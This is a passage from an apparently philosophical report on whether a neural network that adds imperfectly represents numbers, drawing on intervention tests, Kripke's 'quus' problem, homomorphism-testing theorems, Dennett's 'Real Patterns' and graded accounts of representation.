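Successful swaps are evidence that later processing is sensitive to the states, which goes some way towards showing exploitation. They are weaker evidence that the network's success depends on those states. In *Parasite Features*, later layers responded to the fitted carry variable, but the model could add almost as well without it. Researchers therefore need removal tests as well as swaps.

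Swaps also don't show whether the network uses the *relations* among its number states, which Artiga's stricter reading requires. In the three-number task, $x+y$ has 19 possible values and $z$ has ten. A network could store the answers to all 190 combinations in a table and still have an IIA of 100%, even if its states for $x+y$ were in no order. A better test would be to take the offset between two states and add it to other states that weren't used to find it.

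A perfect IIA also doesn't determine which number a state represents. We could rewrite the procedure so that its variable holds $-(x+y)$ and its last step subtracts this from $z$. The predicted answer for every swap would stay the same, so the score would be the same whether we labeled a state 9 or -9. If 9 is the right label, something else must make it so, such as the simplicity of the procedure or how the network uses the same state in other tasks.

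### How many contents a combined procedure has

Pîslar and colleagues' combinations could be read as showing that layer 7 represents $x$ on some inputs and $x+y$ on others. On this reading, the network uses different states on different inputs, rather than one state whose content changes, because each procedure keeps its own alignment. The directions for $x$ and $x+y$ were found separately, though they may overlap.

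Their results don't establish this, because they assigned inputs to procedures by looking at which swaps had succeeded. Selecting this way makes any uneven set of results look better. The sets are too large to have come from independent chance successes, at least at high faithfulness in the logic task, but a real pattern could be something other than a switch between procedures. The scores also cover only swaps within each set, so they don't show what happens when the base belongs to one set and the source to another.

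A bag of heuristics could produce the same pattern with a single method. Suppose that by layer 7 the network has completed part of the addition on every input, and that later neurons do the rest. Swapping $x+y$ would then add some support for the new answer but leave some for the old one. The swap would succeed on inputs where the new answer had more support and fail on the others, even though the network used the same method on all of them.

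This seems at least as plausible as a switch, given how gradually the scores change from layer to layer. The two explanations make different predictions. If the network switches between procedures, some feature of the input should determine which one it uses, as $x \leq 3$ does in the illustration, and a rule found on some sums should correctly predict the procedure used on others. If the sets reflect close competition, the failed swaps should be those in which the old and new answers have similar scores, and strengthening the swapped values slightly should make many of those swaps succeed.

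## Whether an imperfect match can single out addition

Intervention scores and geometric scores both compare a network with a target that researchers have already chosen. The example adder shows how much depends on this choice. We can define an operation on the numbers from 0 to 99 that has the network's fault built in:

$$x \diamond y = \begin{cases} x+y-10 & \text{if both units digits are 8 or 9,}\\ x+y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

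The network's answers match this deviant operation, $\diamond$, on all 10,000 pairs and addition on only 9,600. If the best structural match determines what the network's states represent, they represent $\diamond$, and 57 is the correct answer to 28 + 39. By the same reasoning, no network could ever make a mistake, because we can always define an operation by listing the answers the network gives. Anyone who thinks 57 is an error has to explain why we should prefer a 96% match to a perfect one.

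### Kripke's "quus"

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about people in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and now answers "125" to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. In that case the answer should have been 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition. The person's past answers fit both operations, so they can't settle this.

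The problem also arises for sums a person has already answered. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, argues that the sceptic can question "125" even if the person has answered 68 + 57 before, since what someone has said is not the same as what they meant. The example adder supports this, because it accepts only 10,000 problems and we still have to choose between addition and $\diamond$ after listing every problem it will ever answer.

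In one respect the example adder is a harder case than Kripke's, because quus and addition fit the person's answers equally well, whereas $\diamond$ fits the network better than addition does. A closer parallel is the "error problem" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Smith systematically forgets to carry, and so answers "28" to 19 + 19, as the example adder also happens to do. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if Smith's dispositions to answer determine what "+" means, then Smith means an operation without carrying, and 28 is right.

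*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models, treating the training data as past use. The models tested were nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths covered in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six methods from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it. Barman and colleagues think a model that had acquired the rule should add longer numbers correctly too, or get worse gradually as limits on memory or precision took effect.

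Some models add accurately up to the lengths they were trained on but fail on longer numbers. An operation that equals addition up to some length and then differs from it would match such a model better than addition does, so these models are a real counterpart of Kripke's quus. Their failure on longer numbers is weaker evidence about what their states represent within the trained range. Barman and colleagues note that success on longer numbers depends heavily on how a model encodes the positions of digits, so a model could fail on a ten-digit sum because it pairs digits from different columns.

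### Naturalness

David Lewis replied to Kripke in 1983 that addition is the more natural candidate. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs a separate rule for a second kind of case. The definition of $\diamond$ has the same defect.

This reply works less well for the example adder than for Kripke's adder. On the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a word refers to the most natural candidate that is consistent with how people use it. Addition is consistent with everything Kripke's adder has said, but not with the example adder's 400 faulty answers, so it is ruled out before we compare naturalness. Lewis also assumed that nothing in the person amounts to an intention to treat large numbers differently, but something in the example adder does make those 400 pairs come out differently.

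We could let naturalness outweigh some misfit, for example by preferring the shortest complete description of the network's answers. If the 400 errors fell on random pairs, specifying those pairs would take about 2,400 bits. A deviant operation would need that list in its definition, so addition would be the only short rule that came close to matching the answers. But the example adder's errors follow a pattern that can be stated in one line, so the shortest complete description of its answers is the definition of $\diamond$. This preference therefore favours addition when errors are scattered, but it selects the deviant operation when they are systematic, which is the case we needed help with.

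Paul Boghossian objects more generally that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both the properties that figure in laws of nature and mathematical functions. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) suggests one way to make "going on in the same way" precise for functions, by using symmetries to characterise rule-following functions on lists. A comparable requirement for addition would be that raising either number by 1 always raises the result by 1. Addition is the only operation that meets this requirement and gives 0 + 0 = 0. The deviant operation violates the requirement, since $17 \diamond 8 = 25$ but $18 \diamond 8 = 16$, so $\diamond$ is in a clear sense less uniform than addition. But the network violates it too, and we would need some reason to judge the network by it.

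### Ideal conditions

Another reply is that only dispositions under suitable conditions count. Someone who adds badly when drunk still means addition by "+". On the version Jared Warren developed in 2020, people mean addition by "+" if they give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and if the proportion of other answers tends to zero as they make more attempts. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with their general cognitive functioning. Warren appeals to the conditions in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved to avoid defining interference as whatever produces wrong answers.

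This may deal with occasional slips, but the example adder gives 57 for 28 + 39 every time. Over a long run of random problems, it gives about one wrong answer for every 24 right ones. We could idealise further and ask what it would answer without the part that causes the fault. But our only reason for treating that part as interference is that the network would give the sum without it. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, makes this kind of objection to appeals to ideal conditions, which assume a standard of correctness they are supposed to explain.

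The same difficulty affects Qwen3-4B, whose carry errors seem to come from a noisy estimate of the carry. Calling the other influences on that estimate "noise" already assumes that it is an estimate of the carry.

Berg also argues that a match with addition can approach 100% and still be compatible with a different rule. Someone could quadd on every prime-numbered attempt and add on all the others. The deviant attempts would make up 16.8% of the first 1,000 and 7.8% of the first million. Their proportion tends to zero, although there are infinitely many of them.

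### What training corrects

Training could provide a standard that doesn't depend on how the network is disposed to answer. Suppose the example adder's training included 28 + 39 = 67. Whenever the network favoured 57, the training procedure adjusted its weights to make 67 more likely. The fault survived, but no training step rewarded 57. The network's training therefore supports addition over $\diamond$, even though its behaviour fits $\diamond$ better.

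According to Barman and colleagues, Kripke's own solution also relied on correction, holding that a way of extending a rule is correct if it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. They object that a model being tested is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. That is true of testing, but during training the model's answers affect how it answers later.

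I find this reply the most convincing, but it depends on the training data. If the data included no pairs in which both units digits were 8 or 9, every training example fits $\diamond$ as well as addition, and the problem of quus returns.

Training also acts on the network's answers. It can make 67 the answer the network should have given, but it doesn't establish that any internal state represents 57. On a structural theory, what a state represents depends on the relations among the states, and these match the relations among the numbers imperfectly. We therefore need to know whether an imperfect match can still pick out one assignment of numbers to states.

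### Maps that almost preserve addition

Mathematicians have answered a version of this question for groups. A group is a set with an operation that works like addition in three ways: moving the parentheses in a sum does not change the result, there is a zero, and every member has an opposite that cancels it. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The application to content is this report's own, since the mathematical works below are not about representation.

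Suppose that a network stores each number from 0 to 112 at one of 113 positions around a circle, and combines two positions by an exact rotation, much as the network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained does. Let $f(x)$ be the position for $x$. If the network has misplaced some of the numbers, $f$ is not a homomorphism, but it may be close to one. The homomorphisms are the maps

$$h_c(x) = cx \bmod 113, \qquad c = 0, 1, \dots, 112.$$

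With $c = 1$ the numbers go round the circle in order, and with $c = 5$ each number is five positions after the previous one. Two different homomorphisms, $h_c$ and $h_d$, agree at $x$ only if $(c-d)x$ is a multiple of 113. Because 113 is prime and $c - d$ is not a multiple of it, they agree only at $x = 0$.

The points where $f$ matches $h_c$ and the points where it matches $h_d$ therefore overlap in 0 at most, so the two counts add up to no more than 114. If $f$ matches $h_c$ on 58 points, it can match any other homomorphism on at most 56. A match on just over half the points is enough to determine a unique nearest homomorphism. (A match on 57 is not quite enough, because a rival could tie.)

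Other groups require a better match. Modulo 100, the map that sends every number to 0 and the map that multiplies by 50 agree on all the even numbers, so a homomorphism is guaranteed to be the unique nearest one to $f$ only if it matches $f$ on more than 75 of the 100 points.

We may not know in advance which homomorphism to compare $f$ with. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test that doesn't require this. It picks pairs $x$ and $y$ at random and checks whether

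$$f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y).$$

An exact homomorphism always passes. A map that passes often enough must be close to one. The original results covered groups in which the order of the two members makes no difference, as in addition. Ben Or, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing, and Distributions Close to their Self-Convolutions*, extended them to all finite groups. They proved that if the proportion $\delta$ of pairs that fail is below 2/9, then some homomorphism differs from $f$ on at most a proportion $\tau$ of the points, where $\tau$ is the smaller solution of

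$$3\tau - 6\tau^2 = \delta.$$

If 4% of pairs fail, $\tau$ is about 1.4%, so at most one number on a circle of 113 positions can be out of place.

The proof finds the homomorphism by a kind of vote. Suppose the network has put 40 at position 30 and every other number where it belongs. To find where 40 should be, we compute $f(40+x) - f(x)$ for every $x$ and take the most common result. The result is 30 for $x = 0$ and 80 - 30 = 50 for $x = 40$, but it is 40 for the other 111 values. So the relations among the other states determine where the state for 40 should be, and show that it is in the wrong place. This is very close to what a structural theory needs to explain an error in a single state.

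Ben Or and colleagues use a rounding map to show that the limit of 2/9 is exact. The map divides each number modulo 243 by 3 and rounds to the nearest whole number, modulo 81. It sends 4 to 1 but 8 to 3, so the test fails on 4 + 4. The test fails whenever both numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, or both leave 2, which happens for exactly 2/9 of pairs. The map therefore passes on 7/9 of pairs, or 78%, yet it agrees with each homomorphism at only three of its 243 points. For a map that passes slightly more often, the theorem guarantees a homomorphism that agrees with it on about 91% of the points.

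### When the operation is at fault

These results assume that both operations are exact and that only the map has faults. The example adder has correct labels but a faulty operation. To compare it with groups, we can drop the hundreds digit from every result, which turns addition into addition modulo 100. The network still differs from addition modulo 100 on 400 of the 10,000 pairs.

Ivanyos, Le Gall and Yoshida (2011), in *On the distance between non-isomorphic groups*, used the testing theorem to prove that if two groups on the same set have different structures, their operations give different results for at least 2/9 of all pairs. For example, Smith's rule, which adds two-digit numbers without ever carrying, is a group operation with a different structure from addition modulo 100. The two disagree whenever the units digits sum to 10 or more, which is 45% of the time. Since the example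 adder differs from addition on only 4% of pairs, it must disagree with Smith's rule on at least 41%.

Smith, however, fits that rule perfectly. If we prefer group operations because they are more regular, we have no reason to say that Smith is adding badly rather than following another rule well. Only something like training or a community's corrections could show that Smith is adding.

Groups with the same structure can be closer, because exchanging the labels of two numbers changes only part of the table. Vojtěchovský (2007), in *Distances of Groups of Prime Order*, proved that for a prime $p$ greater than 7, any other group operation on the same $p$ elements differs from addition modulo $p$ on at least $6p - 18$ pairs. For 113, that is 660 of 12,769 pairs, or 5.2%. An earlier formula by Aleš Drápal, which Vojtěchovský quotes, gives a minimum of 576 pairs for addition modulo 100. The example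 adder differs from addition on only 400 pairs, so its deviant operation is not a group operation.

Addition fits the network better than any other group operation, even one that shares some of the network's errors. The network differs from addition on 400 pairs, so another group operation that fit it at least as well would differ from addition on at most 800, or 8%. By the testing theorem, that operation would have to be addition with two labels exchanged. But the exchange changes at least 576 results, and at most 120 of these can be among the 400 pairs the network gets wrong. The operation would therefore differ from the network on at least 456 pairs, which is more than 400.

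This is a substantial result for a structural theory. A 96% match is enough to exclude every other homomorphism in the circle example and every other group operation in the example adder. It doesn't exclude $\diamond$, which we had already left out by considering only groups.

That decision is a version of Lewis's appeal to naturalness. It is precise, which partly answers Boghossian, but it needs a justification from outside the theorems. The way people use the network's answers might provide one. If they rely on it to total long lists of numbers, they need the same total however they group the list, which addition gives them and $\diamond$ does not. This justification again depends on what the network is for as well as on the structure of its states.

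### Small errors everywhere

The testing theorem counts how often a map fails, but ignores by how much. That suits rare, large errors better than a code that is slightly off for almost every number. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability* describes a theorem for the second case. In 1940, Stanisław Ulam asked whether a function that nearly preserves an operation must lie near one that preserves it exactly. Donald Hyers gave a partial answer the next year. Suppose that $f$ is a function between two Banach spaces (the real number line is the simplest example), and that for all $x$ and $y$

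$$\lVert f(x+y) - f(x) - f(y) \rVert \leq \varepsilon.$$

Then there is exactly one additive function $a$ that stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere.

Hyers found $a$ by repeated doubling. Setting $y = x$ shows that $f(2x)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $2f(x)$, so $f(2x)/2$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $f(x)$. Doubling again adds at most $\varepsilon/4$, then $\varepsilon/8$, and so on, and these amounts never total more than $\varepsilon$. The values therefore settle down to a limit,

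$$a(x) = \lim_{n\to\infty} 2^{-n} f(2^n x).$$

There can't be two such functions, because any difference between them would double each time $x$ doubled, and eventually they could not both be within $\varepsilon$ of $f$.

The argument also works if the inputs are whole numbers. Without the modular arithmetic, the rounding map, which divides by 3 and rounds, is never more than 1/3 away from exact division by 3, which is additive. A map can therefore fail to be exactly additive for 22% of pairs and still have only small errors. The relevant theorem depends on whether later processing tolerates small errors, as rounding does, or needs exact values.

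Hyers's theorem requires an unlimited range of inputs. On the range from 0 to 99, the maps $n \mapsto n$ and $n \mapsto 1.01n$ always differ by less than 1, so a code with errors of about 1 could be close to both. A network that handles only small numbers may have a code that fits addition well without fitting one scale exactly.

Themistocles Rassias later allowed the error to grow with the numbers, up to $\theta(\lVert x\rVert^p + \lVert y\rVert^p)$ with $0 \le p < 1$. There is still a unique additive function near $f$, although its distance from $f$ also grows. Later work covered every other $p$ except 1, the case where the error is a fixed percentage of the numbers.

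### Which labels are left

Even a perfect match with addition leaves some freedom in labelling the states. True sums stay true if we double every label (28 + 39 = 67 becomes 56 + 78 = 134) or negate every label. Adding 1 to every label makes them false, since 29 + 40 is 69, not 68. The imperfect match leaves the same freedom, since the example adder still gets 96% of sums right when we double or negate its labels.

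Measurement theory deals with this sort of freedom, as Suppes explains in *Representation Theory and the Analysis of Structure*. The number we assign to a pebble's mass is unique only once we have chosen a unit, such as grams or pounds. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit also requires a choice of zero. A scale that records only order, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any relabelling that keeps the order. Addition, like mass, fixes the labels of number states only up to a choice of unit, except that order is needed to exclude the negative labels. Modulo 113 there is no order to preserve, and multiplying every label by the same number, from 1 to 112, works equally well.

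Choosing a unit removes the remaining freedom. If we know which state stands for 1, addition determines the rest, because 2 is 1 + 1 and so on. The obvious choice is the state that the numeral "1" produces. But this choice assumes that the numeral stands for the number 1, so the states would get part of their content from the numerals. People who think the states represent only numerals would not accept this choice as independent evidence that the states represent numbers.

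Multiplication is a better source of a unit, because rescaling the labels breaks it. Doubling the labels turns 3 × 4 = 12 into 6 × 8 = 24, and negating them turns it into (-3) × (-4) = -12, both of which are false. Multiplying every label by $c$ preserves multiplication only if $c^2 = c$, which means $c$ is 1 (or 0, which gives every state the same label). If a network uses the same states to add and to multiply, only the ordinary labels fit both. Llama3-8B probably uses the same states for its operands in both operations, since it encodes them separately from the operator. But it multiplies less accurately than it adds, so its match with multiplication is imperfect too.

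A more radical relabelling changes the operation. Suppes points out that if we replace every number $n$ with $2^n$, addition becomes multiplication, because $2^3 \times 2^4 = 2^7$. Mathematically, states that fit the numbers 3, 4 and 7 under addition fit 8, 16 and 128 under multiplication equally well. The network's own multiplications help us choose between these descriptions only if we refuse to relabel multiplication as well. If we do relabel it, the operation that took 3 and 4 to 12 now takes 8 and 16 to 4,096, which is a definite but unfamiliar operation. Excluding this reading again requires an appeal to simplicity, or to what the network's answers are for.

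Suppes proposes that a numerical statement about measured things is meaningful only if its truth is the same under every permitted labelling. By this standard, we can't say from addition alone that the example adder's state after 28 + 39 represents 57, since it would represent 114 if we doubled the labels. But we can say that the state is wrong, because 57 and 67 remain different when both are multiplied by the same non-zero number. This assumes that the operation is addition, since under $\diamond$ the state is right on every such labelling.

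## Inaccurate, vague, graded or absent content

If the example adder's operation is addition, its state after 28 + 39 is wrong, but we can't infer the state's content from that. The state could have a definite but false content. The facts could leave open which number it stands for. It could represent a number only to some degree, or well enough for some tasks, or not at all. These views are easy to confuse because all but the last let us say that the network represents numbers "imperfectly".

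### Accuracy, determinacy and status

"Imperfectly" can describe a representation's accuracy, which is how often or how closely it is right. A road map with half its roads in the wrong place is inaccurate, but we may still know exactly which town it represents.

It can also describe determinacy, how far the facts narrow the content to one candidate. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition*, imagine a map of Sydney whose layout also mirrors New York's. If mirroring alone decided content, the map could be accurate about both cities, and nothing would determine which one it represented.

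It can also describe status, which is how far something qualifies as a representation at all. In *From representations in predictive processing to degrees of representational features*, Rutar, Wiese and Kwisthout (2022) describe a car that warns its driver about obstacles. If the car makes the same sound whenever something is too close, it only detects obstacles. If the sound gets louder or higher as the obstacle gets nearer, the sounds mirror the distances, and a rich enough range of sounds might make the system a structural representation. Facchin argues that status comes first, since a state must represent something before it can represent one thing rather than another.

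Accuracy also differs from level of detail. In an example from Rutar and colleagues, you predict that a friend will order green jasmine tea, and she orders black tea with vanilla. Your prediction was detailed but wrong, whereas the less detailed prediction "tea" would have been right. Similarly, 226 - 68 is 158, so a state with the content "157" is detailed but wrong, while one with the content "from 150 to 180" is coarse but right. The coarse content can still be determinate, because it can be a settled fact that the state stands for that range.

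A similarity score of 0.8 or a 70% success rate for swaps doesn't show which of these things is imperfect.

### A definite number that is sometimes wrong

Cummins would say that the state after 28 + 39 has the content 57 but the target 67, so its content is definite and false.

The best argument for a definite content is that assigning the state a single content explains both the network's successes and its failures. Whichever problem produced the state, it leads to the numeral "57", and to 58 if the network then adds 1. If the state stands for 57 every time, we can see why the network gets 50 + 7 right and 28 + 39 wrong. We would lose this explanation if the state's content varied with the problem.

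The main objection is that the closest structural match can't determine that the content is 57, because the deviant operation $\diamond$ fits the network better than addition does. A defender has to appeal to training, or to a preference for regular operations, and structure then only partly determines the content.

### Two candidates for one state

A second labelling becomes a serious rival if the example adder makes errors more often. The adder's fault currently affects four of the hundred combinations of units digits (8 and 8, 8 and 9, 9 and 8, 9 and 9). Suppose the fault spreads to fifty combinations and still makes each affected answer 10 too low. As before, we drop the hundreds digit from every result, so 10 less than 5 is 95.

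On the ordinary labelling, where $s_n$ stands for $n$, half of the network's sums are now true. But suppose that $s_n$ stands for $n - 10$ instead. The states for 28, 39 and 57 then stand for 18, 29 and 47, and 18 + 29 really is 47. The same thing happens with every faulty sum, because

$$(x-10)+(y-10) = (x+y-10)-10.$$

The shifted labels make all the faulty sums true and all the correct ones false. With half the combinations faulty, the two labellings fit equally well, so structure gives us no reason to prefer either.

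We could conclude that the content is vague. Philosophers often treat vague words with a method called supervaluation, which considers every admissible way of making the word precise. A claim is definitely true if it is true on all of them, definitely false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indefinite. Applied to the state after 28 + 39, with 57 and 47 as the candidates, the method gives these results:

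| Claim about the state | If it stands for 57 | If it stands for 47 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its number ends in 7 | true | true | definitely true |
| Its number is above 60 | false | false | definitely false |
| Its number is above 50 | true | false | indefinite |
| It stands for 57 or for 47 | true | true | definitely true |
| It is in error | true | false | indefinite |

The state definitely stands for 57 or for 47, but it is not definite which. This differs from a coarse content such as "57 or 47", which would be correct whenever the right answer was either number.

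This view is attractive because it commits us to no more than the facts support. If two labellings fit equally well, choosing one would be arbitrary, but we can keep whatever they agree on.

The last row of the table is the main problem. We wanted content to determine when a state is wrong, but here it doesn't. The network's behaviour also isn't vague, since the state always leads to the numeral "57". Someone who lets numerals help to fix content can use this to rule out 47, but then a match with numerals, rather than with numbers, may be determining the content.

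### Patterns that survive noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends something close to the vague view, although he is writing about beliefs and doesn't use supervaluation. He begins with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all as five black bars on a white background, with different amounts of random noise. The bars are still easy to see in a picture with 25% noise, but they have disappeared in the noisiest one.

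Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every dot. "Five black bars, except for the following dots" is shorter if there are few exceptions. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that mentioning the bars does not shorten the description.

We can apply the same test to a network that makes scattered errors, where each error is equally likely to be any of the 99 wrong numbers. Listing all 10,000 answers takes about 66,400 bits. Alternatively, we can say "addition", then list the sums the network gets wrong and its answer to each.

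| Wrong answers | Bits for "addition" plus exceptions | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5,100 | 92% |
| 40% | 36,200 | 45% |
| 90% | 64,400 | 3% |
| 99% | 66,400 | none |

The saving shrinks steadily as the error rate rises and reaches zero only at 99%, the error rate of pure guessing. So by Dennett's test, addition is a real pattern even in the answers of a network that gets 90% of its sums wrong.

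Several real patterns can exist in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and allows for a high rate of error. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with only 5% errors. Brown thinks Jones's pattern is only apparent, but both of them get rich. Which pattern is preferable depends on how much errors cost and how much effort the predictions take. Describing the example adder as adding with 4% noise is like using Jones's pattern, and describing it as computing $\diamond$ is like using Brown's. The second description is better here, because $\diamond$ takes only one more line to define and leaves no errors, but addition still passes the test.

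In a footnote, Dennett describes a case even closer to the two labellings. Two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but interpret it as carrying out different computations, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which computation it is really carrying out has no answer. This is harder to accept for a trained network than for a machine with no history, because the corrections made during training give us some grounds for counting one set of outputs as the errors.

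Dennett's account also fits how heuristics produce an answer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor would expect a clear pattern in behaviour to come from an equally clear process inside, with noise added later. Dennett replies that order can also emerge from "very many concrete minutiae". In his example, a program starts with blurred bars and repeatedly places a narrow window, three dots high, at random. Each time, all the dots in the window take the colour of the majority. Sharp edges gradually appear, although no step draws an edge.

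In a bag of heuristics, many small contributions combine to produce one top score. Dennett thinks people's beliefs seem more definite than they are because people express them in separate words, and the same caution applies to numerals. The answer "158" looks equally definite whether the network had a state for 158 or merely scored "158" slightly higher than "168". So even if a network's answers match addition, that doesn't show that any of its states has a number as its content.

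### Degrees of representing

We could say that a state is a representation only to some degree, instead of asking which number it represents. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, propose a "rich continuum of degrees and types of representationality" in place of a simple division between what represents and what doesn't. According to Rutar and colleagues, this continuum extends from processes that respond directly to their surroundings to processes that run without any outside stimulation. A process's place on it depends on how much computation is needed to turn its input into something the system can use.

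Rutar and colleagues make the weaker claim that certain features of representations come in degrees. They say they are not arguing that representationality itself does. One such feature is structural similarity, which can increase if a system uses more of the relations among its states or if its states make finer distinctions. As an example of finer distinctions, suppose two maps show five cities in the same places and use darker dots for bigger cities. A map with three shades gives more information about the cities' sizes than a map with two.

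The other feature is decoupling, or independence from the current stimulus. Llama-3.1-8B shows something like this when it answers "what month is six months after August?" using the number 14 as an intermediate step, because neither the question nor the answer contains that number. The decoupling is only partial, since the intermediate state still depends on the question.

The argument that representation comes in degrees is that systems range from simple detectors to detailed maps, with no obvious point at which representation begins. Borderline cases don't make the concept of representation useless, just as they don't make "tall" useless. Rutar and colleagues mention that their work could be the basis for a graded account of representation itself, in which finer-grained and more decoupled structures would be more representation-like, but they think this would take a whole research programme.

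Grading how much a state represents by how well it matches arithmetic confuses inaccuracy with a lack of representational status. A map that shows half the roads in the wrong place is still fully a map. If a state represented less as it became less accurate, a very inaccurate state would hardly misrepresent anything, because it would hardly represent anything. The features that Rutar and colleagues discuss avoid this problem. For instance, the example adder has a hundred distinguishable states however many sums it gets wrong, so errors don't change its level of detail.

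### Good enough for the task

On a different proposal, success at a task determines how good a match has to be. Lee and Calder, in a summary quoted by Williams, say that a structural representation explains how a system performs a task when the outcome depends on a component that resembles something relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. A natural addition is that the match need only be close enough for the task. An underground railway map badly distorts distances but keeps the stations in order. That is enough for passengers, but the map would be a poor guide for someone walking the same route.

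This view is appealing because it judges the match by what it helps to explain, instead of by a score that researchers chose. A network used for rough estimates may not need exact sums. The example adder is never off by more than 10, so it would be good enough for any task that tolerates an error of that size. Adding a list is much more demanding. If the errors are independent, the adder has only about a 46% chance of summing twenty numbers correctly, because it has to get all nineteen additions right.

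The threshold applies to the network as a whole, so we could know that 96% is good enough without knowing what the state after 28 + 39 represents, or whether that state is wrong. It is also unclear what follows if the match is too weak. We could say that the network represents numbers inaccurately, which would explain its failures, or that it doesn't represent numbers, in which case we would need another explanation for the failures.

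In Nirshberg and Shapiro's thermostat, the match between a metal strip's curvature and the temperature explains why the thermostat succeeds, but not why it switches the heating on. If we glue down the strip so that it no longer responds to temperature, its curvature still controls the heating in the same way, but the room gets too hot or too cold. Similarly, the state $s_{57}$ leads to the numeral "57" whatever the problem was, and its match with the numbers explains only why that answer is sometimes right. Nirshberg and Shapiro add that the same is true of simple detectors, and that even if a match explains success, this doesn't yet show that content does.

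### No number content

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that similarity between brain states and the world can help an animal succeed, but they think content plays no role in that success. In their view, the similarity doesn't make the brain states true or false. Tide levels vary with the position of the moon, so we can use them to make true or false claims about the moon. It doesn't follow that the tide itself has content about the moon, or that it misrepresents the moon when our inference is wrong. They make the same point about the column of mercury in a thermometer.

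They also reject the argument that a system must have content if it can detect and correct its failures. They imagine a system with a set of keys, only one of which opens a certain lock. It tries the keys one at a time until one turns. The system responds to each mismatch, but no part of it represents the lock as having a certain shape. On their view, a network that reduces its errors during training wouldn't need content either.

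Segundo-Ortin and Hutto doubt even the standard example of place cells. In a 2007 experiment by Johnson and Redish, rats often paused at a fork in a maze, and during the pause their place cells fired for locations along one path and then the other. Philosophers have taken this as evidence that rats use an internal map to plan. But Johnson and Redish noted that considering future possibilities would also require a mechanism for evaluating the paths, and Segundo-Ortin and Hutto argue that no one has yet shown how or where this happens. Such doubts are easier to investigate in a language model, where researchers can change a state and follow its effects.

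Their argument is strongest against theories on which similarity alone produces content. It is weaker against theories that also require exploitation and a history of training, because the tide wasn't selected for its match with the moon. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that a history of selection can explain which things a system responds to, but not under which description it represents them. A frog's visual system might represent its target as a fly, as food or as a black dot. Similarly, a network might represent the number 57 or the numeral "57".

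The dispute may also be partly about wording. Even if we never say that the state after 28 + 39 has a false content, we will still want to distinguish states that match their targets from states that don't, because the difference explains which answers are right. This distinction will explain much of what structural theorists wanted accuracy to explain.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, offers a narrower reason for doubt. Neural networks have "statistical encodings", which compress regularities in their training data, but Wu reserves the term "content-manipulable representation" for states that meet stricter conditions. One is that a mismatch must count as a failure for the system's own organisation, not just for an outside observer. The example adder doesn't meet this condition, because it uses $s_{57}$ the same way after a wrong sum as after a right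 one. Wu takes no position on whether states that fail the strict conditions should be called representations in some weaker sense.

One could also accept that the network has content but deny that the content includes whole numbers. On this view, its states represent only local patterns, such as "ends in 7" or "between 50 and 60". The best argument for this view is that individual heuristics respond to these patterns. The objection is that some models, apparently including Gemma4-12B, have a state for the whole result that later processing uses. The view is therefore more plausible for models that use only a bag of heuristics than for all models that add.

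### When the errors increase

These views differ most clearly if the example adder's fault spreads from four combinations of units digits to 40 and then to 90, with each wrong answer still exactly 10 too low. The table shows what each view implies about the state after 28 + 39, or about the network if the view implies nothing about a single state.

| View | 4% wrong | 40% wrong | 90% wrong | Change |
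|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite, using the better-fitting labels | 57, in error | 57, in error | 47, correct | Sharp, at 50% |
| Definite, using labels fixed by training | 57, in error | 57, in error | 57, in error | None |
| Vague | 57 | 57 or 47 | 47 | Two blurred changes |
| Graded by the best match | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Smooth, lowest at 50% |
| Good enough for exact sums | Yes | No | No | At the pass mark |
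| Good enough if an error of 10 is harmless | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Similarity never gives content | No content | No content | No content | None |
| Only local patterns | "Ends in 7", correct | "Ends in 7", correct | "Ends in 7", correct | None |

The "47, correct" in the first row is surprising. When 90% of the sums are faulty, the shifted labels fit 90% of them and the ordinary labels only 10%. If the better fit decides the content, the network adds well again, and its mistakes now lie in how it reads and writes numerals. For example, the numeral "28" produces a state for 18. This seems the wrong way to describe a network that people trained to add 28 and 39. That is a good reason to let training help fix the labels, but then structure alone no longer decides the content.

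The vague view gives two candidate labellings only when the error rate is in the middle range. For example, if a labelling is admissible when it fits at least a third of the sums, both are admissible at error rates between about 33% and 67%. That threshold is arbitrary, so we shouldn't treat these limits as sharp. As the fault spreads, accuracy on the ordinary labels keeps falling, while determinacy falls and then recovers.

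The pass mark for exact sums depends on the task. If a user needs 95% of answers to be right, the network passes with an error rate of 4% and fails above 5%. The change from passing to failing is sharp if someone sets a definite pass mark, and blurred if success just means doing reasonably well.

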